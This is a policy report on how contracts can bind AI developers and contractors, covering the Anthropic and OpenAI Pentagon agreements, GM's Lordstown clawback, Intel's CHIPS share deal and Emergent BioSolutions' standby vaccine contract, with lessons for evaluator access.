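Some evaluators are easier to take over than others. METR is a nonprofit and has no shareholders to buy out, although its board could merge it with another organisation or transfer its work. Apollo Research became a for-profit company in 2026, so a buyer could acquire it. A developer could also hire the six people who know its systems without buying the company. The contract could cover this by naming the key staff and counting it as a change of control if half of them leave for the developer within a year.

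### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon broke down because the Pentagon changed its policy partway through the term, without any change in Anthropic's ownership. The Pentagon's AI office had awarded Anthropic the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, identifies it as an "other transaction", which falls outside the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Tillipman explains that the parties to such an agreement have only the dispute procedures and exit rights they negotiate.

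*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by Mowshowitz, gives the fullest public description of the safeguards, drawing partly on private sources. Anthropic built a model for classified networks, Claude Gov, and trained it to refuse some requests. Separate classifiers could block a request or flag it for later analysis. Anthropic's engineers also helped the military deploy the system and could monitor the queries it received.

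Accounts of the limits on use differ slightly. According to Mowshowitz, the contract explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the decision to kill. Tillipman reports that Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included these use cases. An explicit prohibition would be easier to enforce than the absence of a permission. Mowshowitz also does not know which safeguards the contract guaranteed and which the Pentagon merely allowed. If the engineers were there only because both sides found it sensible, Anthropic had no right to keep them in place once the Pentagon objected.

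In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. His memo also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to renegotiate, and the two disagreed about what the contract would permit in future. By Mowshowitz's account, nobody had complained that Claude Gov refused a request it should have accepted, and Anthropic had not objected to anything the military had done with it.

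Anthropic and the Pentagon settled most of the text. One obstacle was that the Pentagon wanted to add "as appropriate" to its promise to keep human oversight and the ability to switch the system off. Anthropic's lawyers thought this would let the Pentagon decide that oversight was not appropriate. Late in the talks, the Pentagon offered to drop most uses of the phrase, and Anthropic offered to allow some work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). But the Pentagon insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans, and Anthropic refused.

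On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months because no other large language model was yet running on its classified networks. The military was reportedly using Claude in operations in Iran at the time. A six-month phase-out would end in late August 2026, about ten months before the agreement was due to expire.

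Anthropic does not seem to have had the same freedom to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. If the government would not let Anthropic leave, the company could hardly enforce its limits by threatening to do so.

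By 10 March Anthropic had sued in a federal court in California over the designation and Trump's order. It also planned to challenge a second designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. Even if Anthropic won both cases, the Pentagon would not necessarily have to keep buying Claude, because a court can strike down the company's exclusion from government business without restoring its contract.

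The safety work at risk was the monitoring of classified use. Anthropic had built the refusals and classifiers around its own model, so removing the model would remove them too, and its engineers would no longer see the queries. The loss is hard to measure because there are no public figures on how often these safeguards blocked or flagged anything. Testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre fell under a separate agreement and was still going on in May, more than two months after Trump's order. This is a practical reason to keep evaluation and commercial supply in separate contracts, because a dispute over one can end both when they share a contract.

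### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. The two sides had started negotiating that Wednesday and signed on Friday. Altman later admitted the deal was "rushed" and announced amendments on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter backing Anthropic from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Neither company's contract is fully public, but Tillipman and Mowshowitz together give enough of the terms to compare them.

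| Term | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | No "all lawful use" clause | "All lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use without a human in the decision to kill | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human |
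| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and on-site engineers | OpenAI's own safeguards, with cleared staff and cloud-only deployment |

Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same if the law changed, but OpenAI's depend largely on the law and the Pentagon's policies, so it matters which version applies. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

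Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published wording does not freeze the law as it stood at signing. A reference to lawful purposes ordinarily means whatever is lawful at the time of use. To apply only the law on the date of signing, parties add a freezing clause. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI has not published one. The closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed with regulators to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court read those words to cover laws that Congress passed later.

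Other parts of their argument are less convincing. They rely on a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court refused to make a railway honour a couple's free lifetime passes after Congress had banned free passes. That law made it illegal to keep the promise, whereas OpenAI has to worry about a change that gives the Pentagon more freedom. If the Pentagon loosened its policy on autonomous weapons, it could still legally follow the stricter rule with OpenAI's models. A promise about one supplier's product would also not stop Congress from legislating. A carefully worded contract could therefore probably hold the Pentagon to the 2026 standard, even though the published clauses appear not to.

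The strongest evidence for OpenAI's reading is that the weapons clause cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023. Mowshowitz sees a case that this binds the parties to the 2023 version, but thinks the directive is not much of a barrier in practice. The same clause also refers to "Department policy" without a date, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the Pentagon can change its policy whenever it wants. A contract that promised an evaluator access "in line with the developer's safety policy" would have the same weakness, unless the parties attached a dated copy of the policy and agreed that later versions apply only if they give the evaluator more access.

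The amendments of 2 March added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers the use of personal data that the government buys commercially, and OpenAI says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new language was an improvement if both sides act in good faith. He then described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might evade it. The clause mentions FISA, under which "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance. The clause also bans tracking and monitoring, but the lawyer could argue that both words imply watching someone over time, and that they therefore don't cover a single search for people who had visited a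 certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York.

Tillipman has a similar concern about the word "intentionally", which may not cover information about individuals that emerges as a by-product of a broader task. She also doubts that OpenAI could do much about a violation. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government generally has to keep working and claim money afterwards. OpenAI has not disclosed which type of contract it signed, and it may not have even that procedure. It could terminate the agreement, if the contract allows, but by then the Pentagon would already have used the system in the disputed way.

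This leaves the technical safeguards as OpenAI's most useful protection. The models run in the cloud, where OpenAI says it can update its classifiers and check that the Pentagon is not crossing OpenAI's red lines. A classifier can block a request immediately, so OpenAI does not have to discover a breach months later and then collect damages. But the contract also allows all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which provision prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the lawful-purposes provision to prevail.

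Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for officials to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On that view, OpenAI's safeguards will last only while its models are clearly better than those of a less demanding supplier. A firmer contract would state that the Pentagon accepts the safeguards' refusals for the full length of the contract, and that OpenAI need not weaken the safeguards to satisfy the clause on lawful purposes. OpenAI may have obtained such a commitment, but it is not in the clauses the company has published.

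## Repayment clauses: General Motors at Lordstown and Intel's chip grants

None of the published agreements with AI developers requires a developer to return money if it breaks a promise. American states often include such a repayment clause, or clawback, when they subsidise a factory. General Motors (GM) received $60.3 million in Ohio tax credits on condition that it kept its Lordstown assembly plant running, but it closed the plant in 2019. The resulting $28 million clawback was the largest that Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks business subsidies, knew of in 2020.

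### What GM promised

The credits came under two agreements made in 2008. According to ProPublica's *GM Closed the Lordstown Auto Plant*, one was worth $46.1 million and required GM to retain 3,700 employees for 15 years and operate the plant until 2027. The other was worth $14.2 million and required 200 new jobs and operations until 2039. The state's announcement, reprinted by ECJ News, gives the end dates as 2028 and 2037. The Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Demands General Motors Pay Back $60 Million* says GM promised to keep the plant open through 2028 and the jobs through 2040. These differences could have decided a dispute in 2038, though they hardly mattered in 2019.

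GM created more than 800 jobs and, by its own account, exceeded its targets through 2016. Then demand fell for small cars like the Chevrolet Cruze, which Lordstown made. ProPublica's *Republicans and Democrats Agree GM Should Pay Back the Taxpayers of Ohio* reports job losses of 1,200 in January 2017, 1,500 in July 2018 and the last 1,600 in March 2019. On those figures, about 3,100 people still worked at the plant after the first cut, roughly 600 fewer than GM had promised. Ohio did not tell GM that it would seek a refund until March 2020, three years after that cut.

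### The settlement

The state's development agency recommended that GM repay everything. GM asked it to forgive "all, or a significant portion" of the credits, citing the market for small cars, the pandemic, its six other sites in Ohio and a battery plant it planned to build beside the old factory. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, replied in a 63-page brief that if the state accepted a business decision as an excuse, it would have no legitimate basis for reclaiming an incentive from anyone else.

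In September 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, which had the final decision, approved a compromise. GM would refund $28 million and spend $12 million in the Mahoning Valley, the region around the plant, by the end of 2022, according to The Business Journal's *Tax Authority Says GM Owes $28M for Violating Lordstown Agreement*. WFMJ's *GM to invest $12 million in Valley as part of settlement* reports that $5 million of the $12 million was for Youngstown State University and $3 million was for a water tower in Lordstown. The authority also granted the battery plant a new tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million over 15 years.

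| What counts as recovered | Amount | Share of $60.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the state | $28.0 million | 46% |
| Refund and local spending | $40.0 million | 66% |
| Refund and local spending, less the new credit | $26.2 million | 43% |

Strictly speaking, Ohio recovered 46%, because only the refund went back to the state. Greg LeRoy, who runs Good Jobs First, also counted the local spending and called the result "two-thirds of a loaf", though he thought Ohio should have pursued the full amount. The lowest figure is too harsh on the state, because Ohio gave the new credit in exchange for a promise of 1,000 new jobs.

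GM's $28 million refund is only slightly below an estimate of what it would have owed under a declining clause, which requires repayment only for the unexpired part of the term. If both terms began in January 2009 and ten full years counted toward each, GM would have owed about half of the larger sum and two-thirds of the smaller, or between $31 million and $33 million in total, depending on which end dates apply. Ohio does not appear to have calculated the refund this way.

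The agreements allowed for a compromise. ProPublica reports that they let the state consider market conditions and GM's other operations in Ohio before it settled on a sum, and Selak (2020) reports that the state gave these as its reasons for accepting less. A 2014 version of the statute on retention credits, Ohio Revised Code's *Tax credits to foster job retention*, requires the authority to weigh the same two factors. It caps the refund at 100% of the credits if a company leaves during the credit's term, and at 75% if it leaves after the term but while it is still required to keep operating. Ohio could therefore demand full repayment at most, and GM had reason to expect to repay less.

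Ohio also wanted more business from GM. The battery plant, a $2.3 billion joint venture with LG Chem, was due to employ about 1,100 people, and Tennessee had competed for it. Governor Mike DeWine said in June that the state was "not actively pursuing" the money, and his deputy, Jon Husted, said he wanted Ohio to be a "reliable partner" for the company. Yost offered to sue GM if it refused to pay, but he could not make the authority ask for the full amount. A safety funder that hopes to work with a developer again would have a similar reason not to press for repayment.

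### Deterring exit and refunding the public

A repayment clause may give a company a reason to stay, and it returns some of the public's money if the company leaves. At Lordstown, the clause did not keep the plant open, but it recovered nearly half of the credits.

The sum was probably too small to affect GM's decision. Yost's brief put the full $60 million at 1% of the $6 billion that GM expected to save. This overstates his case, because the $6 billion was GM's estimate of the annual benefit of a company-wide restructuring that included several other plants and thousands of salaried jobs. But if Lordstown accounted for only a twentieth of the savings, GM would still have gained $300 million a year by closing it, five times the largest refund Ohio could claim. In the earlier formula, C was greater than L even before any discount for settlement. Full repayment came to about $16,300 for each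 of the 3,700 promised jobs, roughly three months' pay for someone earning $30 an hour.

The refund was also small compared with the damage. Researchers at Cleveland State University estimated that the closure would eliminate nearly 8,000 jobs and more than $8 billion in economic activity in the region. The local school district had received about $800,000 a year, a tenth of its budget, in property tax from the plant. A refund paid to the state treasury does not automatically reach the school district, which may be why the authority directed some of GM's money to the valley.

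To deter a company from leaving, the state has to take more than the company saves by going, which may be many times the original subsidy. A fair refund covers only the years that the public paid for but did not get. If a funder paid an AI developer $20 million for five years of evaluator access and the developer ended it early, a repayment clause would let the funder recover the money for the remaining years and spend it on other safety work, but the clause would do little to stop the developer from ending access before a launch worth billions.

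### How often public bodies enforce these clauses

Some years before the GM settlement, Good Jobs First looked for national statistics on clawbacks and found that none existed. It did find that the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives companies cash grants for creating jobs, had reclaimed at least $1.3 million from 12 projects between 2004 and 2009.

The Ohio Auditor of State's *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures* (2025) gives a more detailed count for Ohio. Auditors compared the jobs and payroll that companies reported with what their contracts required. They also asked the development agency what it had done about 92 tax credits and 20 loans that earlier audits of awards due in 2021 to 2023 had found noncompliant.

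The agency had reclaimed money in five of the 92 tax credit cases. It recovered about $2.16 million, including $1.5 million from one company, Inogen. In another 31 cases it reduced the rate of the credit or shortened its term, and in four it ended the agreement without asking for anything back. The auditors found either no follow-up or incomplete corrective action for 39 of the tax credits and 19 of the 20 loans.

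These figures make enforcement look somewhat worse than it was. Most of the companies had missed targets for new jobs or payroll, which is less serious than closing a plant. The 39 cases also appear to include 12 in which the agency said the company had complied or come close, but the auditors did not obtain the documents to check. The agency treats a company as substantially compliant if it meets 90% of its targets, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Compliance With State Awards for Economic Development* (2021). The audit does not include the total amount at stake in the 92 cases, so the share recovered cannot be compared with GM's 46%.

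Ohio cut future credits about six times as often as it reclaimed past ones. A funder that cuts a future credit, or withholds an instalment as Cavendish did, does not have to recover money it has already paid. This supports paying an AI developer in instalments, each released after the funder confirms that the promised access or computing power was available in the previous period.

Instalments help only if the confirmation is reliable. In 2025 the auditors checked a sample of 14 companies' annual reports against supporting records. Eight reports matched, four did not, and two companies supplied no records, so a funder that relied on the reports alone would have missed problems at six companies.

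### When the public side changes the terms

A public body can also avoid a clawback by lowering the target. Jensen and Thrall found that this was common at the Texas Enterprise Fund, based on documents they obtained through public records requests for 90 of its 164 grants. According to a passage quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, many companies had renegotiated, usually to promise fewer jobs, hire more slowly or count employees differently. In many cases the parties signed the amendment just before the clawback would have applied.

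Public Seminar gives the example of Comerica, a bank that received $3.5 million for bringing 200 jobs to a new headquarters. It later renegotiated to count jobs at its subsidiaries and executives' jobs, including its chief executive's. Companies with amended contracts were 15% to 24% more likely to contest the researchers' requests. Jensen and Thrall think these companies wanted to protect their reputations after publicly promising more than they delivered. The link does not prove that motive, and because 74 files are missing, the study cannot give an exact renegotiation rate for the whole fund.

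The Texas Tribune counted more than a dozen awards for which the governor's office relaxed the job targets or deadlines. The office and the companies blamed unforeseen events such as the recession, and some of the changes may have been sensible, since a hiring target set in 2007 could have been out of reach by 2009. But an official who announced a subsidy also has a reason to prefer a quiet amendment to a public failure. The Associated Press (2020) reported a similar complaint from Yost in Ohio, who said the development agency had changed grant terms so that recipients complied after the fact.

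Companies can also leave the stricter of two agreements. UT News' *The Bait and Switch of Austin's Economic Development* (2019) describes nine companies that withdrew from incentive agreements with the city of Austin before it had paid them, giving up $6.4 million. Firms including Dropbox, eBay and Facebook still tried to collect millions from the state's Texas Enterprise Fund. Austin published its contracts, but the state did not put its own online or have the jobs independently verified.

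If the promisee lowers the target before the promisor misses it, there is no breach, and L falls to zero in the formula for when breach is profitable. A contract for evaluator access could make that harder by requiring the funder and the evaluator both to approve any reduction and to publish it before it takes effect. The parties could still adapt to a real change in circumstances, but the evaluator could refuse an amendment that only spared the funder an embarrassing dispute.

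### Intel's exchange of obligations for shares

The federal government went further with Intel in August 2025, when it dropped its repayment rights and became a shareholder. In November 2024 the Commerce Department had awarded the chipmaker up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor factories. Intel was to receive the money as it reached milestones at sites in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Under the law, the department could recover money from projects that missed their completion dates. Companies with large awards also had to share returns above an agreed projection, up to 75% of the grant.

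By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS award. Under the new deal the government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. It funded the purchase with the unpaid $5.7 billion of the award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel announced that the government would remove the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion to give the company "permanency of capital". The two sides also removed the milestones from the $5.7 billion, and Intel received it within days. They kept some restrictions, including limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries.

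| Event | Grant terms of 2024 | Share deal of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel delays or drops a factory | The government can withhold unpaid money and may reclaim some of the rest | The government keeps its shares but has already paid the $5.7 billion |
| Intel does much better than expected | The government gets part of the excess, up to a cap | The government's shares rise in value, with no cap |
| Intel sells control of its contract chipmaking business | Change-of-control limits apply | The government can buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share |

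Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that the Biden administration had been giving Intel money for nothing and that taxpayers should get shares in return. He left out the profit-sharing terms, but he was right that the shares were likely to be worth more. The government paid $20.47 a share, and the price closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, for a paper gain of about $1.9 billion. Profit sharing on the full CHIPS award could have brought in at most $5.9 billion, and only if Intel beat its projections, which was unlikely after it lost almost $19 billion in 2024.

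There was also a case for dropping the clawback. Intel was short of money, and demanding repayment would have taken cash from the factories the grant was meant to support. Ohio's record suggests that officials might never have demanded repayment.

Losing the milestones mattered more, because they had let the government withhold money. Intel had already postponed its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or later. Under the 2024 terms, the department could have withheld the money for that site until construction caught up. After August 2025, it had no such payments left to withhold from the CHIPS award.

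The government's shares in Intel do not replace that power. The government agreed to take no board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommends, so it lacks the kind of veto it obtained through a special share in U.S. Steel. It may even gain financially from a closure. If investors approved of Intel abandoning an expensive factory, the share price would rise and the government would profit from the loss of capacity it had paid for.

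Critics in Congress and at free-market think tanks mostly objected to state ownership. Senator Rand Paul called the deal a step toward socialism, and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute argued that politics would increasingly drive Intel's decisions. Intel warned investors that the government's large stake could hurt its sales abroad, about three-quarters of its revenue, and limit its chances of future grants.

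The right to buy a further 5% is the deal's closest equivalent to a retention clause. It lasts five years and applies only if Intel's ownership of its contract chipmaking business falls below 51%. At the August 2025 share price, the government would have gained about $1.2 billion by exercising it, at the expense of other shareholders. At $40 a share, it would gain $4.8 billion. The deterrent therefore grows as Intel's share price rises, whereas GM's liability could never exceed the credits it had received. But the right covers only the sale of the business. If Intel kept full ownership, it could close every factory it had promised to build without giving the government the right to buy more shares.

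## Paying for standby capacity: Emergent BioSolutions and the Holly Springs vaccine plant

A standby contract pays a company to keep capacity ready for an emergency that may be years away. A breach is hard to spot because a plant can stand idle whether or not it is ready. At Lordstown in 2019, by contrast, anyone driving past could see that GM had stopped making cars. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed three standby contracts for vaccine plants in 2012. When Covid-19 arrived eight years later, neither of the two plants still in the programme could reliably make vaccine on a national scale.

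### What the government paid for

During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, the United States made an effective vaccine, but most people could not get it before the virus had spread. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concluded that the country needed "nimble, flexible capacity" to respond to any threat (HHS fact sheet, 2012). In June 2012 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies, awarded contracts to Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Novartis in Holly Springs, North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System.

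*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three duties. Each site had to help other firms develop and make their products, train workers, and be able to deliver at least 50 million finished doses within four months of a flu pandemic. Between emergencies, the sites could do commercial work as long as they made their flu capacity available when HHS asked.

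The contracts could last up to 25 years, but HHS had committed to much less. According to SAM Daily's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012), a reprint of the federal award notice, Emergent's contract had a base period of eight years and 24 one-year options. HHS could let any option lapse, so the company could not count on income from the later years. During the base period, HHS paid mainly for building and equipping the plants. It would buy production and readiness under the options, through separate orders.

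| Site | Federal money for building and equipment | Site's own share | Production orders before Covid-19 | Covid-19 reservation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $136.7 million | $62.0 million | $32.1 million | $506.4 million |
| Novartis, later CSL, Holly Springs | $89.6 million | $30.9 million | None | None; it left in 2018 |
| Texas A&M | $176.7 million | $112.0 million | $1.1 million | $272.4 million |

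These are GAO's figures for 2012 to 2021. They leave out an earlier federal contract for building the Holly Springs plant.

### Ready on paper

GAO distinguishes capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (the skilled staff, materials and quality controls a plant needs to make a product reliably). HHS bought a good deal of capacity, and Emergent officials said the renovation roughly doubled what their plant could produce.

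The sites needed regular work to stay capable, and they had very little. Before the pandemic, BARDA spent about $4 million a year on production orders across the whole programme, while officials estimated that keeping one facility ready cost $30 million to $60 million a year. A 2018 joint review by BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. BARDA's orders were for small batches, such as material for clinical trials, so staff got little practice at commercial-scale production.

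The contracts included a readiness test in which BARDA was supposed to assess each site and declare it ready. But declaring that a site could provide development services would have obliged BARDA to pay fees to keep it ready, and BARDA had no money for them. Officials told GAO that they avoided the declaration for that reason. A funder that writes a similar test into an access contract should have someone else run it, because the funder may avoid declaring a site ready if that would oblige it to pay.

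The government's right of priority also made the plants less ready. Officials from two sites said drugmakers hesitated to place work with them because the government might displace their orders in an emergency. The sites therefore lost customers whose orders would have kept their staff in practice. The government may not have gained much in return, since the Defense Production Act already lets it put its own orders for medical supplies first at any company. In 2020, HHS gave its order at Texas A&M a formal priority rating for national defence (HHS 2020).

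At GAO's range of costs, keeping the Baltimore plant ready for the eight-year base period would have cost $240 million to $480 million, less than the emergency order HHS eventually placed there. This comparison makes readiness look a little better than it was, because HHS could not have known in 2012 which plant it would need, and keeping all three ready would have cost $720 million to $1.4 billion.

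### The order of May 2020

On 24 May 2020 BARDA placed an order worth about $628 million with Emergent under the 2012 contract. Of this, $542.7 million was for reserved capacity and $85.5 million was for expanding Emergent's vial-filling lines (Emergent BioSolutions, 2020). Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore was to make the active ingredient of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Those companies paid Emergent separately for production, under contracts worth $482 million and $174 million.

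The order, BARDA (2020), has firmer readiness terms than any published agreement with an AI developer. Until the end of 2021, Emergent had to "maintain the reserved capacities in a state of readiness" to manufacture to federal quality standards. It had to report monthly on available capacity and any problems, submit a quarterly production schedule and admit BARDA's staff for site visits. The fees covered the reservation even if Emergent manufactured nothing, which is normal for standby capacity. But the redacted text that HHS released does not appear to require Emergent to pass a trial run before it was paid.

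A second order, worth $30 million, was for more capacity at Bayview. BARDA scheduled three payments of $10 million, one for each monthly report from October to December 2020.

Less than three weeks after the May order, the two sides extended the base period of the 2012 contract, which was about to expire, by four and a half months. BARDA's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* gave Emergent until 1 September 2020 to submit a plan for "achieving the pandemic influenza objectives", which covered the main capability it had promised in 2012.

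### Warnings and contamination

BARDA knew of serious problems at Bayview before it placed the order. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), quotes a BARDA analysis of 1 April 2020 that found "substantial evidence" of breaches of manufacturing standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant that month and found untrained employees and inadequate separation between work areas. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official responsible for preparedness, later said nobody had told him of these findings before the order.

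On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant "ready to support commercial operations". BARDA's next audit, in June and July, found three critical problems, including poor control of contamination. The government added the $30 million order on 23 July. Emergent's head of manufacturing, Sean Kirk, had written privately in June that saying its quality department had room to improve was "a huge understatement", but in July he told AstraZeneca he was confident in Bayview's quality systems.

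Microbes ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Emergent's plant in October and November 2020. In December, Johnson & Johnson lost about 30 million doses to contamination and equipment failure. On 5 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result from a batch that turned out to contain material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent told HHS three weeks later. In April, HHS ended AstraZeneca's production at the plant, paused Johnson & Johnson's and stopped paying Emergent. Johnson & Johnson's production resumed in August.

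The Democratic-led subcommittee mostly blamed Emergent, and the Trump administration for hiring it. GAO gives more weight to the years without regular work. Texas A&M's experience supports GAO's view, because that site had been almost as idle and BARDA's audits found quality problems at its main subcontractor too. But inexperience does not explain everything at Bayview. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed warning tags from two containers of suspect vaccine, and they put the tags back that evening. A consultant to Emergent wrote that he understood the purpose was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

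In May 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis put the losses at nearly 400 million doses. About 240 million had failed quality checks before the pause, 60 million had expired in quarantine, and 90 million had failed after production resumed. Good Morning America noted that the losses were of the vaccines' key ingredient, measured in doses, not of filled vials. In August 2022 the subcommittee raised the total to more than 525 million because Johnson & Johnson had rejected another 135 million.

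Bayview made enough vaccine for roughly 480 million doses before the pause, and the FDA released about 180 million of them, or 38%. After the plant restarted, supposedly with its problems fixed, it made enough for another 225 million doses, none of which were usable.

### Who bore the loss

HHS ended the contract on 1 November 2021. It and Emergent agreed to use a standard clause that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience. Terminating for default would have required HHS to prove that Emergent was at fault, and HHS wanted to avoid a long and costly legal fight.

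According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Emergent had received $330 million by then and HHS saved more than $320 million. GAO reports that HHS paid $506 million for the Covid-19 reservation, and neither source explains the difference. If GAO's figure is right, the government saved only about $120 million of the original $628 million.

HHS did not ask for any of the money it had already paid to be returned, on the grounds that the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine. Ohio, by comparison, recovered 46% of what it had paid GM. Any savings for HHS came from withholding payments.

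Taxpayers bore most of the loss. AstraZeneca had also paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed, and Johnson & Johnson spent over $11 million dealing with the contamination. Emergent lost the unpaid part of the federal order, and in May 2022 Johnson & Johnson told Emergent that it would end their agreement. Countries still short of vaccine lost doses that might have reached them as donations.

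### Holly Springs after the sale

The Holly Springs plant changed owners while its standby contract was running. BARDA had awarded Novartis about $487 million in 2009 to build a flu vaccine factory there. That contract called for BARDA to pay about 40% of the cost and Novartis 60%. The 2012 contract added duties to provide surge production, help other developers and train workers. In 2015 the Australian company CSL bought Novartis's flu vaccine business and put it into a new subsidiary, Seqirus.

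The 2012 contract passed to CSL by novation, an agreement among all the parties that a new company replaces the old one. Federal contractors generally cannot transfer a contract without the government's consent, so HHS had a chance to check the buyer and insist that it accept the same obligations. The government completed the novation in December 2016, at least 11 months after the sale. An access contract should avoid such a gap, for example by requiring the seller to get the buyer's signature before the sale closes.

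The duties had little time left to run when CSL took them over. The SAM Daily notice gives 31 December 2016 as the end of the plant's base period, so unless the parties had extended it, the contract depended on one-year options after that date. BARDA never placed a production order at the site, and in 2018 it and CSL agreed to end the plant's participation. The novation had bound CSL to the duties, but the government could still release it from them. The 2009 construction contract was separate, and any duties under it may have lasted longer.

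CSL sells flu vaccine every year, so it has a commercial reason to keep trained staff at Holly Springs. That may make the plant more dependable than Bayview. But BARDA never requested surge production there under the 2012 contract, and the plant took no part in the programme's Covid-19 work, so the promise to make 50 million doses in four months went untested through both the plant's sale and the pandemic.

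### Drills

BARDA could have tested Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore before the pandemic with a drill: ordering a full-size batch at short notice, timing it, and counting only the doses that passed release tests. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $2.5 million a batch in the first year of its contract, and each batch held enough ingredient for roughly 15 million doses. At that price, four practice batches a year would have cost $10 million, a fraction of the annual cost of keeping a plant ready. The drills could have exposed Bayview's problems years earlier, though the plant would still have needed regular work, because it takes many production runs to prove that a process is reliable.

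Testing an evaluator's access to an AI developer costs less than testing a vaccine plant's standby capacity. The evaluator could request the agreed access to the newest internal model without warning and record how long it takes to start a complete test. The same method would work for reserved computing power.

### Inspections with consequences

BARDA and the FDA already had the right to inspect Bayview, and their inspectors found the problems, but the fees were not tied to their findings. HHS stopped paying in April 2021 because Emergent had not met manufacturing standards, although the FDA had told the company much the same thing ten months earlier. The contract could have suspended the readiness fee automatically after an adverse inspection, until the inspectors confirmed that Emergent had fixed the fault.

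There was a case for continuing to pay Emergent in mid-2020, when no Covid-19 vaccine existed, spare plants were scarce, and the company needed money to hire experienced people. In such cases, a contract can let the buyer withhold the fee for being ready but pay separately for repairs as the company completes them.

Inspectors also need to arrive unannounced. BARDA had to give written notice of its site visits, and the episode with the warning tags shows that a company can hide problems with even an hour's notice. People who stay in the plant see more. In April 2021, Johnson & Johnson's staff at Bayview saw workers cross a hygiene boundary, then saw it happen again after the area had been cleaned. Two months earlier, Emergent had turned down requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit before an FDA inspection.

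### Payment on delivery

A funder can also make part of the fee depend on passing a drill. Suppose it pays $60 million a year for standby capacity, and the contractor could save $40 million by letting its staff and quality systems run down. If failing the drill costs the contractor $15 million, neglect still leaves it $25 million better off. The funder would have to hold back more than $40 million to make neglect unprofitable, or more than $50 million if a drill detects neglect only 80% of the time.

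The contractor would then get less than $10 million during the year and have to finance the rest of its costs until the drill, which a small company might not be able to do. Quarterly drills would make this easier. With a fee of $15 million a quarter, the funder would hold back a little over $12.5 million at a time, and a contractor that passed would wait three months for it instead of twelve. Penalties for failing to deliver in a real emergency could add to the pressure to perform, as they do in electricity markets.

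BARDA has since moved much further towards paying for results. Its *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2026) invites bids for pandemic flu vaccine from production lines that the government does not maintain alone. It offers fixed prices for vaccine that the government orders and accepts, and guarantees each contractor only $50,000 over up to ten years. The government would no longer pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a plant that cannot produce. But such a small guarantee gives a company little reason to keep more capacity than its ordinary business needs.

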